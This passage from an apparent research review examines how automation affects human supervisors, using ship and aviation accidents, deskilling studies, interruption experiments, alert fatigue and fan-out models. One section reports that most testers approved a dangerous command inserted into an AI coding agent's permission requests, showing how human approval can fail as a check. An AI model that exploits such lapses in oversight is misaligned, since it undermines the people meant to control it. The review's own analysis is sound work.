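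Wickens also describes an experiment with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. They used an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts, and their performance dropped the first time it suggested a manoeuvre that would cause a second conflict. The drop was much smaller for those with an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes. Both groups had handed the same decision to the aid, which suggests that missing information was part of the problem. But the experiment did not include a failure of a less automated aid, so it does not show that more automation made the drop worse.

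### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Accidents provide evidence from real workplaces, although they reveal little about how often supervisors catch a failure in time. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its crew had followed a misleading electronic chart for more than a day. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

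The officers did not have to correct the ship's course, because the autopilot kept it on the planned track. But the NTSB (1997) explains that nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect when the navigation system lost the satellite signal and began estimating the position, and that once this happened, the autopilot stopped correcting for wind, current and sea. An east-northeasterly wind and sea then pushed the ship off its track. The ship drifted 17 miles in more than 24 hours, or less than three-quarters of a mile an hour, which the officers could hardly have felt.

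An officer plotting the position by hand would have needed a new measurement for each point on the chart, and might have realised that the satellite readings had stopped. Lee and Seppelt note that the electronic chart did not show how reliable its position was. They also say that sailors using paper charts check each other's plots and mention their doubts, an informal safeguard that can disappear when a computer does the plotting.

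The crew received evidence that contradicted the chart. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* recounts that a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. Shortly afterwards the ship lurched, and the captain hurried back to the bridge. When the crew increased the radar's range, it showed the coast of Nantucket, and Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, confirmed the true position. The crew could therefore establish where they were soon after they suspected an error, but they had not seen a reason to check earlier.

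In a *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system first among the probable causes of the grounding, and also blamed the company. The officers did rely on the system too much, but overreliance is easier to recognise afterwards. An officer who believes that the ship is in deep water has some reason to discount a report of discoloured water that an officer unsure of the position should act on. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) therefore reconstructed the grounding from the crew's perspective in *On Your Watch*, to understand how the automation had shaped their judgements. They argue that companies buy automation for measurable gains, such as fewer errors and less work, but that it also changes the nature of the work.

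### Patriot air defence

Supervisors of the US Army's Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, have far less time to discover a mistake than the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who had more than a day. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) consider automation unavoidable in air defence because threats approach so fast. In both Gulf wars, Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. It also fired on friendly forces an "unacceptable" number of times, especially in the war that began in 2003, because it misclassified what it was tracking.

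Automation had changed the operators' job from dealing with individual targets to managing the battle as a whole. Hawley and colleagues expect this kind of change to cause two main problems: loss of situation awareness and loss of skill. They argue that operators who have no meaningful part in a system's normal operation are unlikely to work well as its manual backup. To judge within moments whether the computer has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile, an operator needs to know already what is in the sky.

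The case is weaker evidence than the *Royal Majesty* because the report is an introduction to automation for commanders and designers and does not reconstruct the individual incidents. It attributes the friendly fire to the machine's errors and relies on general research to describe what happens to operators. The case therefore shows that human monitoring did not prevent these errors, but not whether the operators had lost track of the situation or had too little time and information to intervene.

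### Skills that fade with disuse

Supervisors can get out of practice even when they know exactly what is happening. Lee and Seppelt warn that long periods of monitoring may weaken people's ability to control a process and to predict how it should behave, which would make them worse at both taking over and checking. Some pilots sometimes switch off the autopilot to stay in practice. Bainbridge made a similar argument in 1983 with little direct evidence, and for a long time few researchers measured the same professionals' skills before and after they began to work with automation.

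In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Doctors still did some examinations without the system. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in these examinations and in those done before the AI was introduced.

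| Period | Examinations without AI | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after AI | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop was 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one patient in 17. It remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

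But the study was observational, and something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. The clinics did far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Doctors who used the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier rate without it. If the AI helped at all, this suggests the later patients had fewer adenomas to find or conditions had become worse for everyone.

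Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose the ability to recognise a growth. They may instead have become less careful because they were used to the AI marking possible growths for them, in which case they might recover quickly once they realised it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could randomly assign clinics to start using AI at different times and test for longer how well doctors find growths without it, including in recorded examinations with known growths. The researchers would need to study trainees separately, because a trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill.

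## How automation breaks work into fragments

Automation usually takes over only parts of a job, leaving the person with the rest and the new work of supervising the machine. The remaining work can be harder than it was in the original job. The easy parts tend to be automated first, leaving the difficult ones. Instructing the machine and correcting its output add new steps, often in an unfamiliar order. Questions, suggestions and faults from the machine may also interrupt the person at any moment.

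### The hard parts stay behind

When governments introduced automated decision-making, it often took over only the easy assignments, according to studies that Simkute and colleagues cite. Officials kept the difficult ones, and their work became harder and more fragmented.

Suppose a benefits officer handles 80 applications in a seven-hour day. Sixty are simple and take 3 minutes each, and 20 are complicated and take 12. If a program decides all the simple ones, the officer gains three hours, which the office will probably fill with another 15 complicated applications. The officer then handles 35 applications a day. A manager who counts applications would see the officer's output fall by more than half, even though the officer now spends 75% more time on complicated applications.

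The simple cases may also have given the officer a rest between hard ones and a reminder of what an ordinary application looks like. Lee and Seppelt warn that when automation takes the easy tasks, operators have less experience and context to draw on for the difficult ones.

### Clumsy automation in the cockpit

The timing of the remaining work matters as well as its difficulty. In the 1980s airlines began flying aircraft with computers that could fly a route once pilots had typed it in, with speeds and altitudes. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reported a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew one such aircraft, the Boeing 757. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload. In a conference presentation, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*,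 Wiener explained that these cockpits demanded less physical work but more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. Workload could go up or down, and near airports crews spent less time looking out of the window.

Wiener called the problem "clumsy automation", meaning automation that lightens work when it is already light and adds to it when it is heavy. On a long, straight stretch of flight, the computer leaves the pilots with little to do. Before landing, they may have to reprogram it while they carry out landing procedures and talk to air traffic control. Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck* gives a sudden runway change as an example of when the computer can add work. The crew that crashed near Cali had just accepted a runway change.

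A flight computer can therefore lower the average workload and still make a flight harder. The table gives invented figures for a flight with five hours of cruising and half an hour of descent and landing, where 100% is the most work the crew can manage.

| | Cruising | Descent and landing | Average over the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the computer | 30% | 85% | 35% |
| With the computer | 15% | 105% | 23% |

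The crew's average workload falls by a third, but they can no longer keep up during the descent. Their spare capacity while cruising doesn't help, because they can't save it for later.

An employer who looks only at the average workload may make things worse by cutting staff. Lee and Seppelt describe this happening on ships. Automation reduces the work of crossing the open ocean, so owners employ smaller crews, which leaves fewer people for the demanding work in port. The difficulty comes from matching the crew's size to the quiet part of the voyage, and it can arise even when the equipment is easy to use.

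*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports incidents that show how a flight computer creates extra work, drawn from a survey answered by 135 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots did so but did not change the cruising altitude in the computer, so the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where the descent should have begun. By the time they had worked out why, its speed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. The computer then made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. To change altitude, the pilots had to update the computer as well as fly the aircraft, and the update was easy to forget.

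Pilots filed 54 reports about a more mundane problem. The airline used three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that one version accepted could be invalid in another. The error message did not explain what format the computer required. Pilots often ran into this when they were short of time, and it sometimes contributed to their flying at the wrong altitude. The survey asked specifically for problems and most pilots did not reply, so it is better evidence of the kinds of problems that can occur than of their frequency.

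Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, explain why the extra work tends to come when operators are already busy. Their "escalation principle" is that the more trouble a process is in, the more its operators have to monitor, think and communicate. If the machine also takes effort to operate, most of that effort comes at the same time. Pilots may have to give the computer many new instructions when there is a storm or a closed runway, but few during an uneventful flight.

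According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, a Federal Aviation Administration review of modern cockpits suggested that manufacturers and airlines had assumed automation would make pilots' tasks easier and had not adequately considered the added task of managing it.

### A new monitoring system in cardiac surgery

Hospitals have had similar trouble. In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) studied physicians who were starting to use a new computer system for monitoring patients under anaesthetic. The researchers observed 22 heart and chest operations, most of which involved a heart-lung machine.

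The system showed information on one screen that had previously come from separate devices. Physicians could choose what to display and how to arrange it. But where they had once only needed to look at the right device, they now had to navigate menus and manage overlapping windows, which could hide a reading they needed.

Cook and Woods found that the extra mental and physical work tended to come at times of high demand. A physician can rearrange the screen at leisure while a patient is stable, but when something goes wrong, the physician wants different information quickly and has to operate the menus while treating the patient.

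The physicians adapted in two ways, which Cook and Woods call system tailoring and task tailoring. They tailored the system by settling on a fixed layout, giving up much of the flexibility that was supposed to be an advantage. They also tailored their own work, using set routines for the menus and dealing with the screen during quiet periods where possible. These adjustments are sensible, but a physician can prepare the screen in advance only for predictable problems.

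The study followed one system while its users were still learning it. It is good evidence of how a monitoring aid can add work at the wrong time, but it does not show how much of that work would remain after several years of practice.

### New steps in a different order

*Ironies of Generative AI*, the review by Simkute and colleagues, identifies four reasons why people lose productivity with AI systems that produce text, code or images:

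- People spend their time evaluating output instead of producing it.
- The system changes the order of their work, adds steps or removes useful feedback.
- Its suggestions interrupt them.
- It makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. The review calls this "task-complexity polarization", which it considers a more precise term than clumsy automation.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of early coding assistants, especially GitHub Copilot when it mainly suggested code as the programmer typed. Programmers now have more capable tools, so these studies are best read as history, but they are still useful as a detailed record of how people's work changed.

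One new step was writing instructions. Some programmers wrote long comments in their code to give Copilot more context, then had to delete them. Similarly, writers using AI tools that needed explicit instructions had to stop thinking about their story or argument and think about what to tell the system.

Another task was adapting the output. Experienced users sometimes combined pieces of several suggestions, or kept the structure of one and replaced its contents. They found this helpful, although the studies did not establish whether it saved time. Beginners could get stuck. James Prather and colleagues watched some of them spend a long time trying to get usable code from Copilot, a pattern they called "shepherding". Others "drifted", adapting a suggestion, deleting it and starting again with the next.

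AI also changed the order of people's work. Long suggestions from Copilot pushed some programmers into writing code before they had decided on an overall design. Designers of manufactured products, who normally worked out the details step by step, had to specify their requirements to an AI system at the start. This is difficult because people often discover what they want by trying things out.

Doing steps in a familiar order also helps people remember what they have done. Simkute and colleagues point out that when automation removes a step, people may lose their place and repeat an action. For example, a physician might forget to record a dose of medicine and then give it again.

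Copilot was most useful for short, repetitive code. In a study by Shraddha Barke and colleagues, the most successful users broke a problem into very small tasks that Copilot could complete. Dividing the problem was the more demanding part, and Copilot could not help with it. An AI agent that plans its own steps can take over much of this work, but the user still has to explain the goal and judge the result, and may have to do both while working on something else.

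### Picking up the thread

Even a rejected suggestion can disrupt the user's work. One experienced programmer in the study by Barke and colleagues knew exactly what to write but stopped to see whether Copilot had come up with something better. Programmers found long suggestions most distracting when they already had a clear plan, and more helpful when they were exploring a problem.

In an influential theory of interrupted plans, Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton propose that each goal in memory has a level of activation, and that the most active goal directs what a person does next. A goal is more active if the person has thought about it often or recently. When the person turns to something else, the suspended goal starts to fade. To resume the task, the person has to bring the goal back to mind, perhaps with help from what is on the screen. The resumption lag is the time between the end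 of an interruption and the first useful action on the original task.

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, measured how long people take to resume a task after an interruption in three experiments. In the first, 12 students set a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons to enter times, a day and a channel. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared, and they had to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their next click after these interruptions, compared with an average of 0.95 seconds between clicks when they worked without interruptions.

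The second experiment used interruptions of up to 58 seconds. The resumption lag rose quickly at first and then more slowly, closely following the curve

lag in seconds = 1.03 + 0.19 × ln(length of interruption in seconds),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The curve gives a lag of about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption and 1.8 seconds after a 58-second one. Each doubling in length adds about 0.13 seconds. Mistakes became more common too. The students' first click departed from their usual sequence 2% of the time after the shortest interruptions and 10% of the time after the longest.

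The third experiment varied what people did during the interruption. Each of 36 students saw a blank screen, followed the aeroplane, or listened to a series of letters and judged whether each came earlier or later in the alphabet than the one before.

| During the interruption | Average resumption lag | Added lag per extra second | Wrong first clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.32 seconds | 0.011 seconds | 2% |
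| Following the aeroplane | 1.61 seconds | 0.013 seconds | 1% |
| Comparing letters | 1.79 seconds | 0.039 seconds | 6% |

The students with a blank screen could keep reminding themselves what to do next. Those comparing letters had little attention left for this, and each extra second of interruption delayed them about three times as much. *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) likewise found that longer interruptions and more complex ones both slowed people down when they returned to a puzzle. Checking an agent's work is probably more like the letter task than the blank screen, because the supervisor has to remember new information and make a decision about it.

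These delays are fractions of a second, and multiplying them by the number of interruptions in a day would not reliably estimate the burden of fragmented work. The students had to remember only which button to press next, and the screen gave them clues, including the mouse pointer, which returned to where they had left it. Someone returning to a half-written argument has much more to remember. Monk and colleagues also draw no conclusions about interruptions longer than a minute. The disruption may not end with the first action, either, since *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, an earlier thesis by Monk, found that it continued after people had resumed the task.

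The timing of an interruption also matters. Simkute and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded faster to interruptions at natural breakpoints, where one part of a task has ended and the next has not begun, such as the end of a paragraph. This fits the theory, since a person who has just finished a paragraph has fewer unfinished thoughts to remember than one in the middle of a sentence. A system that could detect these breakpoints could hold its questions until the person reached one.

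### Working faster at a price

People can make up for interruptions by working faster. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to act as a personnel manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two sets, a "supervisor" contacted them about every two minutes by telephone or instant message, with questions about personnel in one set and about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party, in the other.

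| | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress, out of 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, out of 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort, out of 20 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished the emails about 10% faster when the supervisor interrupted them, and they made no more errors than when they were not interrupted. These times exclude the minutes they spent answering the supervisor. Their emails were only 4% to 7% shorter, so writing less does not seem to explain the whole difference. Mark and colleagues think people sped up because they expected to lose time, and that working faster took more effort and caused more stress and frustration.

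The students in the video-recorder experiment did something similar. They were slow to make their first click after each interruption, but their later clicks averaged 0.51 seconds apart, compared with 0.95 seconds on trials without interruptions. A manager who measured only output might see no problem in either experiment.

It made little difference whether the supervisor's questions were related to the emails. An AI agent's question about the user's own project may therefore be just as disruptive as one about something else. But the sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, and people might not be able to keep up the faster pace all day. The findings also conflict with *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper that found that interruptions slowed work but had no effect on stress. The effect of interruptions probably depends on how much people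 can speed up and how difficult the task is.

### An hour with and without an AI agent

Suppose a planner at a bus company has to clean up a spreadsheet of delays and write a report recommending changes to the timetable. Without an AI agent, the planner works on the spreadsheet from 9:00 to 9:20, talks to a colleague for 3 minutes, goes back to the spreadsheet until 9:43, and then writes the report until 10:00. The planner switches activity three times, and the longest uninterrupted stretch is 20 minutes.

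With an agent, the planner can write while the agent cleans the data. The hour might go like this:

| Start | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Tells the agent how to clean the data |
| 9:04 | Begins the report |
| 9:13 | Answers the agent's question about cancelled buses |
| 9:15 | Returns to the report |
| 9:20 | Talks to the colleague |
| 9:23 | Returns to the report |
| 9:30 | Lets the agent open last year's file |
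| 9:32 | Returns to the report |
| 9:41 | Checks the data, finds a depot missing and sends the work back |
| 9:49 | Returns to the report |
| 9:56 | Checks the corrected data |

The planner now switches activity ten times, and the longest stretch is 9 minutes. But the planner spends only 20 minutes on the data instead of 40, and 37 minutes on the report instead of 17.

The real gain depends on how long the planner needs to resume the report after each of the four interruptions. If each return takes 2 minutes of rereading and thinking, 29 useful minutes remain, which is still a clear improvement. The gain would disappear only if each return took 5 minutes, assuming that returning to the spreadsheet in the other version of the hour took no time. Five minutes is far longer than the delays in the video-recorder experiments, but not obviously impossible for a difficult piece of writing.

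Besides losing time, the planner might not produce the same argument in five short stretches as in one long one, because some ideas may need more than 9 minutes of continuous thought. The planner may also feel more rushed, like the people answering emails.

An uninterrupted hour is unusual even without an agent, however. Monk and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Victor González and Gloria Mark in which office workers switched tasks every three minutes on average, or about 20 times an hour. For people who already work like that, an agent adds to the fragmentation caused by other people, messages and their own habits. It might even reduce that fragmentation by taking over a task that would otherwise require many small steps.

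Users switch to other work while agents run, as some developers did in METR's later experiment. This makes it hard to compare the time an agent saves with the time people lose by switching, especially if they rely on memory.

### Would better design or more practice solve the problem?

Badly designed products and users' inexperience explain a good deal of these problems. Pilots became proficient in routine use of the flight computer through training and experience, and experienced programmers learned to dismiss long suggestions from Copilot. Some of the worst annoyances, such as three versions of the same software with different entry formats, were avoidable.

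Practice does not remove all of these difficulties. Sarter and Woods report that about 55% of the Boeing 757 pilots in Wiener's survey still found the automation surprising after more than a year, and about 20% said there were features they did not understand. In their own survey, even pilots with considerable experience had trouble following what the computer was doing in certain situations. Ordinary flights give pilots little practice in the unusual procedures that cause the most trouble. Programmers could learn to reject suggestions, but they had often lost their train of thought by the time they rejected one. Turning suggestions off avoided the interruptions but also meant losing the help.

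Operators can also remain inexperienced. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught pilots a set of basic functions and left them to learn the rest on the job. Airlines were under pressure to shorten training, partly because people expected automation to reduce the need for it. When an AI system's features change every few months, its users may never become fully experienced with any one version.

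Better design can reduce switching further. In the planner's hour, the agent could have asked about cancelled buses and last year's file at the start, which would have cut the number of switches from ten to six. Also including every depot the first time would have cut it to five, compared with three without the agent. The two remaining extra switches are harder to remove because they come from giving the work to the agent and checking the result.

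Woods and Sarter see the difficulties in cockpits as symptoms of poor coordination between people and machines in general, since they found similar patterns in hospitals. The resemblance is suggestive, but they were looking for problems in both places, and systems that work well attract less attention. Even under the escalation principle, a good design can make each instruction quicker to give, although emergencies will always require more instructions than quiet periods.

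In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI removed most of the second readings and left the others much as before, which shows that automation does not have to fragment work. Machines are less likely to break up a person's work if they take over a self-contained task and return a result that is quick to check. This does not help the benefits officer, whose difficulty comes from the cases the program leaves undecided. A better program would decide some of those cases too, but the remaining ones would be even harder.

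## Alarms, approval requests and several systems at once

The bus planner with one AI agent had to stop writing four times in an hour. With five such agents, the planner could expect about 20 interruptions an hour, some of them before the previous one was over. Every alarm, question and finished piece of work uses some of a supervisor's limited attention. When the systems require more attention than the supervisor has, the supervisor either leaves work waiting or handles it less carefully.

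### Why most alarms can be false

A good alarm lets a supervisor do other work until something goes wrong, instead of watching all the time. But the supervisor has to respond when it sounds, and people have less reason to respond if most alarms are false.

Suppose a device checks a machine at regular intervals. Let p be the chance that the machine has a fault at any given check, h the chance that the alarm sounds if there is a fault, and f the chance that it sounds if there is none. A true alarm requires both a fault and a detection, so its probability is p·h. The probability of a false alarm is (1 − p)·f. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

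p·h ÷ (p·h + (1 − p)·f).

If a device has h = 0.99 and f = 0.01, and the machine it monitors has p = 0.001, then 100,000 checks will include about 100 faults, and the alarm will sound for about 99 of them. It will also sound in about 999 of the 99,900 checks without a fault. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are true, even though the device is correct in 99% of checks.

Detecting every fault would barely change the share of alarms that are true, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001 would raise it to about 50%. If the machine improved and faults became ten times rarer, with the same alarm, only about 1% of alarms would be true. A more reliable machine therefore needs a better alarm, or people will have good reason to trust the alarm less.

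An alarm that is usually false can still be very useful. In this example, someone who investigates every alarm makes 1,098 checks instead of 100,000 and still finds 99 of the 100 faults. If each investigation takes 2 minutes, finding a fault takes about 22 minutes on average, which is well worth it if a missed fault would stop a factory for a day.

The danger is that people will investigate only some of the alarms. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, mention "probability matching", in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true. In this example, a supervisor who responded to 9% of the alarms without being able to tell true from false would find only about 9 of the 100 faults. This is a poor compromise, because if the alarms all look alike and one is worth investigating,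 they all are.

### Doctors and repeated alerts

Hospitals and clinics use software that warns doctors about possible mistakes, but doctors dismiss most of the warnings. People often blame "alert fatigue", which Ancker and colleagues point out can mean two things. Doctors may receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they may gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times.

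To test these explanations, the researchers analysed the records of 112 clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The software gave reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, usually when a clinician opened a patient's record. It also warned about allergies and drug interactions. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug warnings a year, and accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

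About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings repeated an alert that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The table shows how acceptance of reminders differed between clinicians, after adjustment for other factors.

| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Repeats 5 percentage points more common | 10% lower |
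| More patient visits per year | No clear difference |

These differences are relative, so if a clinician accepted 20% of reminders, Ancker and colleagues would expect a similar clinician with one more reminder per visit to accept 14%.

The results fit the idea that too many uninformative alerts make people less responsive. But low acceptance could be a cause of repeated reminders as well as a result, because an ignored reminder may come up again at the next visit. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by overload alone. The researchers suspect that these clinicians had more patients taking many medicines.

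The researchers found little sign that clinicians stopped noticing familiar alerts. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one started with a high acceptance rate that later fell. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in late in the season may already have been vaccinated. However, six reminders are too few to rule out the effect. In an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

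Dismissing an alert can be the right decision, because doctors often have information about a patient that the software lacks. A doctor who has already considered a drug interaction also learns nothing from a second warning about it. In the study, when clinicians dismissed a drug warning the first time, they dismissed 99.9% of its repeats. The study did not check which dismissals were justified, so it cannot show how many patients came to harm.

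Some of the evidence on alarms comes closer to showing harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track signs such as pulse and breathing, covers 48 studies of alerting. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some hospitals, staff switched alarms off or ignored ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse. Clinicians still want some alerts, though. One doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted an alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much of the day wondering whether they are.

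### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent can also ask for attention before anything has gone wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%.

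These rates do not show whether people read the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. A perfect supervisor would approve 99.5% of them, and someone who approved everything without reading them would approve 100%. An approval rate of 97% could mean that people are rejecting some harmless requests.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely. That may be right, but users also have more to disagree with in a plan. They might reject a safe one because it solves the wrong problem.

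Anthropic then ran a more informative test, in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected it. (The command never ran.) Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

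This is strong evidence that approval requests can fail as a safeguard, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Even early on, about five in six testers approved the command. They may already have had a habit of approving everything, failed to recognise the danger, or cared less because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. The later decline may not be entirely due to fatigue either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have included more of the people who approved requests fastest.

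Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had written in an earlier article that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes work. That is consistent with replacing most of the requests, because most testers were evidently not reviewing carefully.

Many users had already reduced the number of requests themselves. Almost half the users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The time needed to read requests helps explain this. At 100 requests a day and 20 seconds each, reading them would take 33 minutes, plus the time needed to get back to other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that 20 seconds may not be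 enough, because judging a request properly requires the user to remember the agent's plan and past actions and foresee what the next action might lead to.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of automated systems that one person can keep usefully busy. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, proposes a way to estimate it for people who direct several robots. The estimate depends on neglect time (how long a robot can work acceptably without attention) and interaction time (how long the person then takes to get it going again).

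The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Suppose each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of its supervisor's time. Every 25 minutes, each agent takes up 5 minutes, or a fifth of the supervisor's attention, so the supervisor can manage five agents. In general,

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time.

But a person returning to an agent has to remember what it was doing, as after an interruption. If this takes 3 more minutes each time, interaction time rises to 8 minutes and fan-out falls to 28 ÷ 8 = 3.5. A fan-out of five would then require the agents to work alone for 32 minutes instead of 20.

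An agent that works alone for longer does not necessarily increase fan-out. If it works for two hours and then needs half an hour of checking, fan-out is 150 ÷ 30 = 5, the same as for the agent that works for 20 minutes and needs 5 minutes of checking. Olsen and Goodrich similarly warn that a designer could increase a robot's neglect time simply by making it slower, or by having the user write such detailed instructions that the robot could run for a long time without help. Neither change would save the user much effort.

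They divide interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and instructing it. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and they expect understanding to take longer too. They think understanding each robot's situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots become.

A supervisor working at the full fan-out also has no time for anything else. Someone who wants to spend half the day on their own work can manage only half as many agents.

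### Waiting for attention

The formula assumes that each agent needs attention just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. In practice, two agents may need attention at once, so one has to wait. At other times no agent needs anything and the supervisor is free. Better scheduling could avoid some of this, but nobody can schedule unexpected problems.

A standard queueing model illustrates the effect. The table assumes that agents work alone for an average of 20 minutes and then need an average of 5 minutes of attention. It also assumes that both times vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. An agent counts as busy when it is working or getting attention, but not when it is waiting for attention.

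| Agents | Busy, on average | Average wait | Supervisor's time taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2 minutes | 55% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 6 minutes | 80% |
| 8 | 4.8 | 16 minutes | 97% |

With five agents, the formula predicts that all five will be busy, but on average only four are. Adding three more agents keeps less than one extra agent busy, more than doubles the average wait, and leaves the supervisor with almost no free time. The real result would probably be worse, because the supervisor would forget more about each agent between turns and so take longer to deal with it.

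The consequences of a delay depend on what the machine does while it waits. A coding agent can usually stop until the user returns, but a drone stays in the air, using fuel and perhaps flying towards something dangerous.

Machines may also wait because the supervisor has not noticed that they need anything. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied all these delays for drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles). Their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67% when they included waiting time. The largest delays came from loss of situation awareness, not from queues.

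The fan-out formula treats each machine as independent, which may not be true of AI agents that give each other work. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that delegation between agents speeds up activity and leaves less time between a failure and its consequences. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that failures can arise from the way agents interact. A supervisor who understood each agent separately could miss such a failure, and would need extra time to look for it. Both reports rely mainly on argument here, and neither measures this extra time.

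### Experiments with robots and drones

In *Fan-out*, a 2004 conference paper, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people at a time competed for prizes. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured the average number active. All the robots had the same controls but differed in how they dealt with obstacles.

| Type of robot | Active robots, many obstacles | Active robots, fewer obstacles |
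|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and tries to continue | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

As the formula predicts, people could manage more robots when the robots could go longer without help. The researchers could not measure interaction time directly, because much of it is spent thinking, so they estimated it by dividing the average time a robot stayed active after a command by the number of active robots. If the formula was right, the estimate should have been about the same for all three types of robot, since their controls were identical. In these two competitions, the differences were small enough to be explained by chance.

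The formula worked less well in other conditions. When the researchers made the bouncing robots five times faster, people kept 1.6 active instead of 4.4, and the calculated interaction time per robot fell by more than a quarter. Olsen and Wood attribute the shorter interaction time to people having fewer active robots to monitor and remember. This suggests that people need more time per robot when they have more robots, so the formula probably overestimates how many they can manage.

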